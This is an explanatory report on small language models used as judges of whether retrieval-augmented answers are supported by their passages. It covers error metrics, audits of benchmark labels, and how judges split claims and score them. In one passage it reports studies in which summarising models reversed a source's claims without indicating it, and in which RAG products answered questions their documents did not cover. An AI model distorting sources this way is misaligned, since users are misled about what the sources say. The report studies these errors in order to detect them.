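# Small language models as judges of whether retrieval-augmented answers are supported, and their errors on paraphrase

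## Retrieval-augmented answers and the check for support

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. This lets the model answer from documents that were not in its training data, such as a company's contracts or a hospital's guidelines, and point to where the answer came from. An answer is grounded when the passages support every claim in it, where a claim is one checkable statement, usually a sentence or part of one. Some papers call this property faithfulness or attribution. Language models do not reliably produce grounded answers, so many RAG systems add a second model, the judge, which reads the passages and the answer and labels the answer supported or unsupported. The judge is often small, meaning it has up to about 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

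### How the answer gets written

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on an Android phone. Its design is typical. The developers first split 87 clinical guideline documents into 63,650 passages. An embedding model with 300 million parameters then converted each passage into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. When a nurse types a question, the same model converts it into a list, and the app finds the three passages with the closest lists. The app adds those passages to the prompt with the question, and a generator with about 4 billion parameters writes an answer with citations.

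The sample program in Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge*, a page of software documentation, simply joins the passages with line breaks, puts "Answer based on this context:" in front of them, and sends the result to the model with the user's question. This does not confine the model to the passages, because the instruction is just more text in the prompt and everything the model learned in training still affects each word it produces.

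Suppose an online shop runs such a system over its help pages. A customer asks how long she has to return a jacket, and the search step finds this passage:

> Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery if the item is unused.

The system might answer with a correct paraphrase, a restatement that keeps the meaning:

> You can send an item back up to 30 days after it arrives, provided you have not used it.

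Or it might answer with this:

> Returns are accepted within 30 days of purchase if the item is unused.

That last sentence is a fabrication, the term for content that the passages contradict or do not contain. Only one word has changed, but if she ordered the jacket on 1 June and it arrived on 15 June, her deadline is 15 July according to the passage and 1 July according to the fabrication.

The word "purchase" would probably come from training. Many shops do count from the date of purchase, and a model trained on thousands of their policies can reproduce the usual wording. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of commercial RAG products, ranks this kind of leakage as the largest source of trouble. On questions the product's documents did not cover, the rate of improper answers ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the product's makers had set it to answer or decline when there was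 little evidence. Wrong answers to ordinary questions were rare (64 and 70 out of 3,000 for two of the products), and nearly all of them had retrieved sources attached. The search had found text on the topic that did not answer the question, and the generator answered anyway. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that search repeatedly, also attributes errors to conflicting documents and to models' tendency to overlook information in the middle of a long input.

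A generator can also change a claim that it has been given. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models learn in training in one version and contradicted it in the other. They then asked 22 model versions for summaries. Every alignment-trained model reported the contradicting claim less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points, and some summaries reversed the claim with no indication that they had done so. The documents covered topics like health misinformation and social bias, so the size of the effect on a returns policy is unknown. But a RAG system has a similar task, since it also has to report a source's claims whether or not they are true.

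How often answers contain unsupported claims depends heavily on the generator and on who is counting. When Ren supplied the right passages for 2,989 questions to rule out search errors, the phone's generator contradicted or went beyond them in 2.6% to 3.6% of answers, and another model of the same size did so in 6.3% to 6.7%. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight legal systems with live search and found at least one unsupported claim in 8% to 48% of answers. Most of the affected answers contained exactly one. Their system built on GPT-5 and a keyword search averaged 18 claims per answer on European data-protection law. Only 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but a fifth of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. A reader who checks only a sentence or two of such an answer will usually find nothing wrong.

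### Why a model does the checking, and often a small one

Anyone can compare the two sentences about returns with the passage in a few seconds. A program that counts shared words would get both wrong, because the fabrication shares 12 of its 13 words with the passage and the paraphrase shares only 3 of its 19. Checking for support requires judging meaning, which in practice takes a person or a language model, and there are too many checks for people to do. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small checkers, gives the example of one-paragraph biographies of 110 to 150 words. Each contains 26 to 41 separate facts, so comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

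At that volume, the price of each check matters. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) tested two models on the same 495 human-labelled claims: GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, and jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. At list prices, GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims and jev-1.13.0 about 5 cents. (Both authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells a RAG product.) For a service that gives 100,000 answers a day with 18 claims in each, checking every claim separately against evidence of similar length would cost about $16,000 a day with GPT-6 Astra and under $100 with jev-1.13.0. *MiniCheck* had already reported a large gap in 2024, pricing a run of 13,000 claims at $107 with GPT-4 and 24 cents with its own 770-million-parameter checker.

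The check also adds delay, because to stop a bad answer it has to run after the generator has written the answer and finish before the user sees it. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) puts the delay of most frontier judges at several seconds and trains a model of 3 billion parameters to give its verdict in a single token instead. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, timed a prompted judge, Qwen2.5 3B, at 41 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre graphics card. Small models are slower but still usable on an ordinary processor; *RAGScope* (2026) measured 146 and 223 milliseconds for two small verifiers. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* gives a design target of under 500 milliseconds, so that a chatbot can call the service on every answer.

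Privacy is also a reason to use a small judge, though a less direct one. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a support assistant at a government agency whose rules let no data leave the premises, which excludes a frontier model in the cloud. The agency instead ran a much larger model than a small judge on its own machines, and could tolerate its slowness because it was evaluating past answers and had no user waiting. When the check must be both local and quick, a small judge is usually the only option.

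*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges whose cost per decision varied 49-fold and found that cost did not predict accuracy. This is encouraging for the use of cheap judges, but the cheapest of the eight, GPT-OSS-120B, has about 120 billion parameters, so the result provides little evidence about a judge with 3 billion.

### Measuring a judge's errors

To score a judge, researchers collect claims that people have already labelled and compare the verdicts with the labels. Imagine 100 claims from the shop's assistant, of which the passages support 80 and do not support 20. The judge flags 22 of them as unsupported. The four possible outcomes, with the number of claims in each, look like this:

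| | Judge's verdict: supported | Judge's verdict: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported claim** (e.g. the paraphrase) | Correct pass: 72 | False alarm: 8 |
| **Unsupported claim** (e.g. the "purchase" sentence) | Miss: 6 | Correct flag: 14 |

A false alarm is a supported claim that the judge labels unsupported, and a miss is an unsupported claim that the judge labels supported. This judge raises false alarms on 8 of 80 supported claims (10%) and misses 6 of 20 unsupported claims (30%).

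Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels, is 86%. This is a poor guide, because a judge that passed everything would score 80% on this set without catching any fabrications. Ren met this problem in practice when choosing a model to mark medical answers against physicians' criteria, which is a different task from checking support but involves the same statistics. A hypothetical judge that always answered "met" agreed with the physicians 85.2% of the time. The 120-billion-parameter model that Ren chose agreed only 81.6% of the time, but it recognised 68% of the criteria that the answers failed, while the always-"met" judge recognised none.

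Balanced accuracy removes the reward for going along with the majority. It is the mean of the share of supported claims passed and the share of unsupported claims flagged:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (72/80 + 14/20) = ½ × (90% + 70%) = 80%

A judge that passes everything now scores 50%, the same as flipping a coin. When a benchmark combines several datasets, researchers usually compute the figure for each dataset and average the results, which can give a very different number from pooling all the claims. Do Rosario and Atef got 73.3% for jev-1.13.0 by averaging and 79.3% by pooling.

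Balanced accuracy is an average, so it can hide which error a judge tends to make. In the same experiment, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8% and jev-1.13.0, the cheaper model, scored 73.3%, a statistically indistinguishable result. But GPT-6 Astra missed 28 of the 198 unsupported claims, while jev-1.13.0 missed 46 and offset this with 25 fewer false alarms. A shop mainly concerned with not telling customers the wrong deadline would have reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra.

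Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, here 14 of 22, or 64%. Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%, so recall and the miss rate always add up to 100%. Some papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.67 for this judge.

Precision also depends on how common unsupported claims are. Suppose their share of the shop's claims fell from 20% to 5%, which is within the range of 1% to 18% that Das and colleagues found across their legal systems. In 1,000 claims, the judge, with the same error rates, would correctly flag 35 and raise 95 false alarms. Its precision would fall to 27%, but its recall and balanced accuracy would not change.

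Papers differ on what "positive" means. The definitions above treat an unsupported claim as positive, as do Rathmayr and colleagues and Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*. Do Rosario and Atef treat a supported claim as positive. Under their convention, the same toy judge has a precision of 92% (72 of the 78 claims it passed were supported) and a recall of 90%, and a "false positive" is an unsupported claim that the judge missed. *MiniCheck* uses both conventions. It codes supported claims as 1, but its introduction calls for a low false positive rate "as most generated statements are correct", which makes sense only if a positive is a flagged error. From here on, "positive" means unsupported, and this report uses "false alarm" and "miss" instead of "false positive" and "false negative" wherever possible. Balanced accuracy is the same under either convention.

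The last measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), applies to judges that give a score. The judge in MLflow's *RetrievalGroundedness judge* answers "yes" or "no" with a written rationale, but the Google Cloud service returns a number from 0 to 1, and the deployer must pick the cut-off below which a claim counts as unsupported. AUROC measures how well the scores sort the claims before anyone picks a cut-off. The toy set contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one unsupported and one supported claim. AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the unsupported claim has the more suspect score, with ties counting as half. If that happens in 1,440 pairs, the AUROC is 0.90, while random scoring would give 0.5 on average. For a judge that gives only a yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

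A detector with a good AUROC can still give poor verdicts if its cut-off is in the wrong place. Rathmayr and colleagues compared a classifier that reads the internal activations of Qwen2.5 14B (14 billion parameters) with LettuceDetect-large, a detector with 396 million parameters. The classifier had the higher AUROC, 0.894 against 0.864, but at the default cut-off of 0.5 LettuceDetect-large had the higher F1, 0.792 against 0.763. The researchers advise users to set their own cut-off if unsupported content is more or less common in their answers than in the test data.

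## What it means for a passage to support a claim

A judge's measured error rates are only as reliable as the human labels used to compute them. A label can be wrong because someone overlooked a detail, or debatable because two careful readers may disagree about what a passage supports.

### Two definitions of support

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement s attributable to a set of passages P if a generic hearer would affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", the sentence "According to P, s". They name this property Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The shop's paraphrase passes this test because a hearer would affirm that, according to the help page, you can send an item back up to 30 days after it arrives, provided you have not used it. The "purchase" sentence fails because, on the help page,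 the 30 days run from delivery.

Support can be judged only for a complete statement. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out and the system answers "25 years old", the statement to check is "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released". Rashkin and colleagues had annotators decide whether they understood an answer before showing them the source, since readers who can see the source may use it to fill gaps in the answer. The annotators then judged whether the source supported everything in the answer, and a single unsupported detail meant that the answer failed. In an example from the instructions, an answer that says the New York subway opened in "late 1904" fails because the source gives only 1904.

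The other definition comes from research on textual entailment. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first must also accept the second. Entailment datasets usually label each pair of texts as entailed, contradicted or neutral, where neutral means neither of the other two. *MiniCheck* treats checking a claim as an entailment problem but merges "contradicted" and "neutral" into "unsupported". A claim that the shop allows 60 days and a claim that return postage is free therefore get the same label, although the help page contradicts the first and doesn't address the second.

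For practical purposes the two definitions are the same, although "must also accept" sounds stricter than "with a chosen level of confidence". Both leave open how strict to be, and people who label entailment also have to decide how much to infer. Three of *MiniCheck*'s developers labelled 80 of their own training examples and often disagreed over reasonable guesses. In one example, the claim was that a woman married James Ballard in Spean Bridge, but the passage mentioned only that the couple lived there after the wedding. Most readers would guess that the wedding took place there too, but the passage doesn't rule out another town.

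### What support leaves out

A supported answer can be false. If a shop cut its returns period from 30 days to 14 but nobody updated the help page, the page would still support the answer "You have 30 days from delivery." Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy and left that to a separate check.

A supported answer can also be irrelevant. If a customer asks who pays the return postage and the assistant answers that unused items can be returned within 30 days of delivery, the help page fully supports the answer, but the answer doesn't address the question. The AIS annotators judged a similar answer to be supported when it listed British Invasion bands to a user who had asked about the era.

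Completeness is a little harder to separate from support, because some omissions change an answer's meaning. If a customer asks for all the conditions on returns, "The item must be unused" leaves out the deadline, but it is supported and should pass a groundedness check. "You can return anything within 30 days of delivery" leaves out the condition that the item be unused, which would mislead a customer who had worn the jacket. Under the AIS instructions, an answer is unsupported if missing context makes it misrepresent the source.

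Finally, a passage can support an answer even if the generator didn't use the passage to write it. Rashkin and colleagues tested two sizes of T5, an older language model, that saw the conversation but not the document. Annotators still found that the document supported 22% and 25% of the answers they could understand, compared with 87% to 88% for versions that saw it. The shop's assistant might likewise write "30 days" because that is common in its training data, and it would still write that after the shop changed the page to 45 days. A judge that compares only the text of the answer and the passage cannot detect whether the generator used the passage.

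### Strict and lenient readings

Imagine two careful readers. The strict one accepts a claim only if it follows from the words of the passages, using nothing beyond the language itself and arithmetic. The lenient one also accepts whatever the passages strongly imply to someone with ordinary background knowledge. Both accept the shop's paraphrase and reject the "purchase" sentence. They would probably decide some harder cases like this:

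| Passage | Claim | Strict reader | Lenient reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery. | You have a month from delivery. | Unsupported | Supported |
| Harrison was born on 25 February 1943. His album came out in November 1968. | Harrison was 25 when the album came out. | Supported | Supported |
| The language's consonants include the sound written ɲ in phonetic script. | The language has the Spanish ñ. | Unsupported | Supported |
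| Refunds usually arrive within five days. | Refunds arrive within five days. | Unsupported | Supported |
| Turkey is the easiest place from which to enter Syria. | Turkey is a common route into Syria. | Unsupported | Supported |
| Passage 1: Only verified new users are eligible for an extension. Passage 2: Eligible users may request one extension of seven days. | Verified new users can request seven extra days. | Supported | Supported |
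| Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery. | I can't tell how long you have. | Unsupported | Nothing to check |

Saying "a month" instead of "30 days" makes no difference for the jacket that arrived on 15 June, because June has 30 days. If it had arrived on 15 July, the 30 days would end on 14 August and the month on 15 August, so a customer who relied on the answer could be a day late. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) counts a claim as ambiguous if it gives 1,000 where the document has 1,000.3 and the context does not seem to need an exact figure. A returns deadline needs an exact figure, so the strict reading is better here.

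Arithmetic is less of a problem, since the AIS definition explicitly allows it, but a sum can depend on an unstated fact. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The addition is correct, but a reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim is about the theatrical versions.

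Common knowledge can help a reader interpret something already in the passage, as in the ñ example, and readers can reasonably disagree about whether to allow that. It can also add a new fact. One answer in the AIS study correctly dated the musical *Carousel* to 1945, but the source named the musical without a date. Even a lenient reader should reject the date, because nothing in the source implies it.

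Turning a hedge into a fact can be a more serious error than the refund example suggests. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, describe a news article on whether a fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation. The article said the fraternity would need to establish damages, but the summary said it "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm". This turns an open question into a finding against the fraternity, which is harder to excuse than a missing "usually".

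Both readers accept claims that combine passages, but a checking procedure may not. *MiniCheck* compares a claim with each document separately and passes it if any single document supports it. Neither of the two passages about extensions is enough alone, so a judge used this way will probably reject the supported claim unless someone joins the passages first. Combining statements can also create an error, because two sentences that are each supported may give a false account when a summary puts them in the wrong order.

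Refusals are hard to judge because they may not make a claim about the world. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses an answer claiming that the average cost of adding a second floor to a house could not be determined from the passages. The passages gave a typical range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and up to $500 in some cases. The paper's detector classed the refusal as a conflict with the source. That seems right if the refusal is a claim about the passages, though a very literal reader could reply that a range is not an average.

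The choice of reading also changes a model's verdicts. Seo and colleagues gave GPT-4o a set of ambiguous claims under two prompts. Under the lenient prompt, it was to accept anything the document "strongly implied". Under the strict prompt, which also included nine worked examples, it was to reject a claim if any information was missing. When the ambiguity was in the wording, GPT-4o accepted 83% of claims with the lenient prompt and 57% with the strict one. The worked examples may explain part of the drop, but anyone comparing judges should check that each judge received the same instructions.

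### How two benchmarks got their labels

Much of the evidence about judges comes from two collections of human labels, RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,965 inputs of three kinds: everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, structured data and reviews about local businesses, and news articles to summarise. Six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, responded to every input, producing 17,790 responses. *LUMINA* (2025), a paper on detecting unsupported answers, reports a split of 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing.

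The annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar subjects. They marked the exact words that the source did not support and gave each marked span one of four types. Applied to the shop's help page, the types would look something like this:

- Evident conflict is a plain contradiction, such as "within 60 days of delivery".
- Subtle conflict replaces a term with one that has different implications, such as "undamaged" for "unused". The "purchase" sentence probably belongs here too.
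- Evident introduction of baseless information adds a detail with no basis in the source, such as "return postage is free".
- Subtle introduction of baseless information adds an inference, opinion or sentiment, such as "the shop wants you to buy with confidence".

Added information was more common than contradiction, especially in answers to questions. Overall, 43% of responses contained at least one marked span, compared with 69% of the business descriptions and 29% of the answers to questions.

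Niu and colleagues chose a strict standard. They marked a claim, such as that a restaurant takes credit cards, as unsupported if the information was missing from the source, even if it might be true. They also marked "no Wi-Fi" as unsupported if the Wi-Fi field in the data was empty. Both kinds of claim carry an extra tag, so researchers who prefer a more lenient standard can leave them out.

Two annotators labelled each response independently. They agreed on 91.8% of whole responses and 78.8% of spans, and a third review settled the larger differences. The labels can still be incomplete, because annotators also agree when they both overlook the same wrong word.

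LLM-AggreFact combines existing datasets. *MiniCheck* introduced it with ten, and later versions have eleven, including RAGTruth. Each item is a document, a claim and a human label. The documents include news, interviews and Wikipedia pages, and models wrote nearly all the claims. Only some of the datasets involve retrieval before the answer. Others contain summaries of a single document, or claims for which someone found the evidence afterwards.

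The labels come from different projects, so "supported" does not mean exactly the same thing throughout. The format also removes context by presenting most claims as single sentences. When Seo and colleagues ran a deliberately harsh filter for claims that could not be verified in isolation, it rejected 85 of 100 claims from RAGTruth. One rejected claim reported a four-star rating from three reviews but referred to the business only as "it". A reader with the whole answer would know which business that was, but a judge that sees only the sentence has to guess.

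### What audits of the labels found

Seo and colleagues checked the labels of 1,749 claims from the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact and three other datasets. Four large models judged each claim and explained their reasoning. At least one model disagreed with the human label on 40% of the claims. Another model then assessed the reasoning, and the researchers kept the 344 claims for which it found no fault. Two of the researchers read each of these, taking about four minutes per claim.

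They concluded that the original label was wrong for 117 claims (6.7% of the whole set), the models were wrong for 68, and the other 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The most common source of ambiguity was incomplete or indirect information in the document (38%), followed by wording with more than one meaning (30%). In one case, a betting company had responded to complaints about a tweet with "It was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the claim was that it had apologised.

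These changes reordered the models. MiniCheck-7B, a small judge with 7 billion parameters, ranked second of nine on the original labels but fell to fifth after the researchers corrected the errors and removed the ambiguous claims, as three larger models overtook it. However, the method finds a wrong label only if a large model disagrees with it, so it may favour models that reason like that one. The researchers excluded the four models that had selected the claims, but o1, one of the three that overtook MiniCheck-7B, comes from the same company as two of those four. They warn against applying the combined 16% to the full datasets, since they had filtered and balanced their sample and did not read every claim.

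Yu and colleagues relabelled the RAGTruth test set and found far more to change. An unnamed language model judged each of 2,675 responses and flagged 1,546 where its judgement differed from the original annotation. Two of the authors then reviewed each flagged response independently and settled disagreements by discussion. In 676 of the flagged responses, the original annotators had marked no errors and the new labels mark at least one. By the paper's count, the number of responses with an error rose by a factor of 1.68, which implies an increase from somewhat over a third of the test set to about 60%.

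The relabelling added 3,540 spans:

| Kind of error added | Share of new spans |
|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 39% |
| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 25% |
| Inference stated as fact | 18% |
| Knowledge from training replacing the source | 8% |
| Other | 10% |

Some of these are clearly mistakes in the old labels. An article reported that 100 people on a ship had fallen ill, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew, but the response gave the figures as 100 passengers and 5 crew. Another source named a plaintiff as "Joe Doe", and the response had the more familiar "John Doe". The original annotators missed both errors, although no reasonable reading of the sources supports either claim.

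The largest category is less clear-cut. It includes the Turkey example in the table of hard cases, where the relabellers rejected "a common route", which the original annotators had accepted. The new label may reflect a stricter standard more than a corrected oversight. RAGTruth++, an earlier relabelling of 408 RAGTruth responses, increased the number of marked spans from 86 to 865, about tenfold, while Yu and colleagues report roughly a threefold increase on the full test set. The 408 responses are not a representative sample, since they exclude the business descriptions, but a gap that large suggests that the count also depends on who marks the spans.

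There are other reasons not to treat the new labels as final. The reviewers were developing a detector that they then tested on these labels, and it flags many more responses than most of its competitors. They also reviewed only the responses that the model had flagged, apart from a check of 70 others, where they found over 98% of the labels accurate. That result is reassuring, but the sample is small. *RT4CHART* also gives 1,546 both as the number of responses flagged and as the number whose labels changed. If both are right, the reviewers never kept an original label when the model disagreed with it. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, by contrast, the models were wrong in 68 of the 185 cases that had a clear answer.

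The new labels are probably better at recording small errors of number, name and certainty, which matter for strict groundedness. They are weaker evidence of how often the original annotators were wrong.

### Why some false alarms are errors in the labels

A judge that correctly flagged the 100 passengers would have been scored as raising a false alarm under the original RAGTruth labels. Such label errors can greatly change a judge's scores. The shop's judge appeared to raise 8 false alarms on 80 claims labeled as supported. Suppose a second reading finds a small fabrication in 3 of those 8. The false-alarm rate then falls from 10% to 6.5% (5 of 77), and recall rises from 70% to 74% (17 of 23).

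The two audits changed labels in opposite directions, so it would be a mistake to apply a standard discount to every reported false-alarm rate. The relabelled RAGTruth has many more unsupported responses than before. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, the corrections went mainly from unsupported to supported, which turned apparent misses into correct passes. The instructions may explain part of this difference. Seo and colleagues found suspect labels using models with the lenient prompt, which would tend to pick out claims that the original annotators had rejected too readily. Yu and colleagues accepted only what the source supported and looked for deviations from it. Experts in the AIS study were also stricter than the regular annotators. For instance, they objected when an answer named John Mayer and the source had only "Mayer".

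Researchers can correct labeling errors by rereading the claims on which the judge and the label disagree, but rereading only those claims biases the scores in the judge's favor, since each correction turns an apparent error into a correct verdict. Fabrications that both the annotators and the judge missed still count as correct passes. To find them, researchers also have to reread a sample of the claims on which the judge and the label agree.

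## How a small model decides whether a claim is supported

A judge usually consists of a model and a short program around it. The program breaks the answer into claims, picks the text to compare each claim with, puts a question to the model and combines the verdicts. Suppose the shop's customer asks how long she has to return a jacket and when she will get her money back. The search step finds two passages:

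> Passage A: Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery if the item is unused.
>
> Passage B: Refunds usually arrive within five days.

The assistant answers:

> You can send the jacket back up to 30 days after it arrives, provided you have not used it. Your refund will usually take no more than five days and will include the original postage.

Neither passage mentions postage, so a good judge should accept everything except the last few words.

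### Splitting the answer into claims

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, give this job to a language model. Their prompt asks it to "create one or more statements from each sentence in the given answer". For the shop's answer, the model might return:

1. You can send the jacket back up to 30 days after it arrives, provided you have not used it.
2. Your refund will usually take no more than five days.
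3. It will include the original postage.

Without the split, one verdict has to cover the whole second sentence, which is half right. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) give a similar example in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their program, which splits answers by fixed rules, left "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison" as one claim. The source supported the prison term but not the date. The verifier gave the claim a support score of 0.00, which is correct for the claim as a whole, but a system that deletes failed claims would delete the prison term too.

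Splitting too finely causes the opposite problem. If the program cut claim 1 at the comma, the first piece would be "You can send the jacket back up to 30 days after it arrives", without the condition. A strict judge should reject that piece, even though the original sentence was correct. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a fact-checking paper, discusses this conflict between isolating facts and keeping the context that gives them meaning.

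It is unclear whether splitting answers into statements makes verdicts more accurate. Es and colleagues tested it on 50 questions about Wikipedia pages, each with one answer written from the page and one written without it. GPT-3.5 picked the same answer as the human annotators 95% of the time when it split the answers and checked each statement, and 72% of the time when it gave each answer a score from 0 to 10. But the methods differed in other ways, including that GPT-3.5 had to explain each verdict only when it split the answers, and an answer written without the page is probably easy to spot.

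*MiniCheck* tested splitting single sentences, most of which contained two to four facts, into separate facts and checking each one. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, but that of the paper's own 770-million-parameter judge fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. Checking each fact separately also cost two to four times as much.

Poorly matched evidence may be part of the reason. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims raised balanced accuracy by 4.9 points on one fact-checking dataset when each piece came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when every piece came with the evidence for the whole claim. The size of the pieces also matters. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that verifiers, including one with 7 billion parameters, did not perform best on pieces of the size that a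 standard splitter produced.

Checking one sentence at a time seems a reasonable default for a small judge. Splitting sentences into smaller parts is easier to justify when someone needs to know which part is wrong.

### Resolving pronouns

Claim 3 begins with "It", which is unclear when the claim is read alone. A model can rewrite the claim as "The refund for the jacket will include the original postage", a step researchers call decontextualization. A bad rewrite is worse than no rewrite, because the judge then checks a claim that isn't in the answer.

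Some splitters can therefore leave a sentence unsplit. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tells the model to rewrite a sentence before splitting it, or to return "Cannot be decontextualized". Claimify, introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), looks for sentences that have several plausible readings and no context to settle which is right. In that paper's tests, 99% of the claims Claimify extracted followed from the original text.

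Rewriting claims to replace words like "it" with what they refer to did not help the judges in *MiniCheck*. GPT-4 rewrote claims from seven datasets, changing between 11% and 57% of them, and the average scores of the eight judges tested either stayed the same or fell by up to 1.4 points. The paper suggests that a judge can often infer from the passage what "it" refers to. The paper still recommends the step for RAG, because it is hard to retrieve evidence for a claim that doesn't name its subject.

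### Choosing the evidence

The simplest choice is to show the judge everything that the generator saw. Some small judges can't read that much at once. MiniCheck-FT5, the 770-million-parameter model, takes about 500 words at a time, so its program cuts longer documents into chunks at sentence boundaries, scores the claim against each chunk and keeps the highest score:

P(support | document) = max over k of P(support | chunk k)

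Taking the maximum score across passages makes sense because one passage that states the claim is enough to support it. A deadline stated in passage A is no less supported because passage B doesn't mention deadlines. An average would lower the score of every true claim because of unrelated passages.

Checking each chunk of a document separately fails when a claim needs evidence from two chunks together. Godbole and Jia (2025) found in *Verify with Caution* that a judge with 7 billion parameters marked fewer claims as supported when it read long documents in chunks.

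A program can also search the passages again for the sentences closest to each claim. Mulakkayala and colleagues do this with TF-IDF, a method that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. Their verifier still reads the full source before giving its verdict. A judge that receives only the search results can't distinguish a fabricated claim from one whose supporting sentences the search missed.

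Judges need the source document to do well. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested several models on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, and their balanced accuracy was 57% to 59% without the document and 78% to 80% with it.

### Putting the question to the model

A prompt for the shop's judge could be as short as this:

```
Read the passage and the claim. Use only the passage, not your own knowledge.
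Answer Yes if the passage supports everything in the claim, even if the
claim uses different words.
Answer No if the passage contradicts any part of the claim, or if any part
of the claim is missing from the passage.
```

Passage: Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery if the item is unused.
Claim: You can send the jacket back up to 30 days after it arrives, provided
you have not used it.
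Answer (Yes or No):
```

The words about missing information are essential. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a metric that counts a claim as faithful unless it contradicts the passages, a rule under which the shop's claim about postage would pass. Answers written with passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while answers written without passages scored 0.978 because there was nothing for them to contradict.

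The phrase "even if the claim uses different words" in the instruction is meant to keep the model from marking supported paraphrases as unsupported. It may help, but it can't guarantee that a small model will ignore wording.

The prompt above covers one claim and one passage. The *Ragas* prompt lists all the statements from an answer and asks for a brief explanation and a verdict on each, so the passages don't have to be sent again for every claim. In *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 was about as accurate when it judged all the sentences of a summary in one call as when it judged them separately, and the cost of the test fell from $16.70 to $6.72. The paper tested this only with GPT-4, so a small judge may be less accurate when it judges several claims at once.

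### Reading off the verdict

If the judge writes its verdict as text, a program has to find the verdict in that text. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a separate component, the parser, to do this.

The alternative is to read the model's probabilities. Before a language model writes its next token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it knows. The program looks up two of them, and Mulakkayala and colleagues combine them like this:

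P(support) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Suppose that after the prompt above, the model assigns a probability of 0.82 to "Yes" and 0.08 to "No", with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Then P(support) = 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.08) ≈ 0.91. Dividing by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" prevents the probability assigned to other tokens, such as "The", from lowering the score.

Here are scores for the whole answer, with the earlier "purchase" sentence added for comparison. The numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

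| Claim | Score with passage A | Score with passage B | Higher score | Verdict at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can send the jacket back up to 30 days after it arrives, provided you have not used it. | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.91 | Supported |
| The refund will usually take no more than five days. | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Supported |
| The refund will include the original postage. | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.21 | Unsupported |
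| Returns are accepted within 30 days of purchase if the item is unused. | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.38 | Unsupported |

With a cut-off of 0.3, the judge would still catch the postage claim but would miss the "purchase" sentence.

Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that the support score is not a calibrated probability, so a score of 0.91 does not mean a 91% chance that the passage supports the claim. They compared the scores from their verifier, which has 32 billion parameters and so is not a small judge, with the RAGTruth annotations for 6,921 claims. The verifier scored 2,050 of the claims below 0.10, yet more than half of those (1,098) contained no words that the annotators had marked as unsupported. Some of these 1,098 claims may contain errors that the annotators missed, and the matching of claims to marked words was approximate. Even so, the scores ranked the claims fairly well, with an AUROC of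 0.881, which made them useful for putting the most suspect claims first.

### Combining the verdicts

*Ragas* reports the share of claims that passed, which it calls faithfulness:

F = |V| / |S|

Here |S| is the number of statements in the answer and |V| is the number the judge found supported. The shop's answer scores 2/3, or 0.67. A refusal that makes no claims has no score because |S| is zero, so the program needs a separate rule for it.

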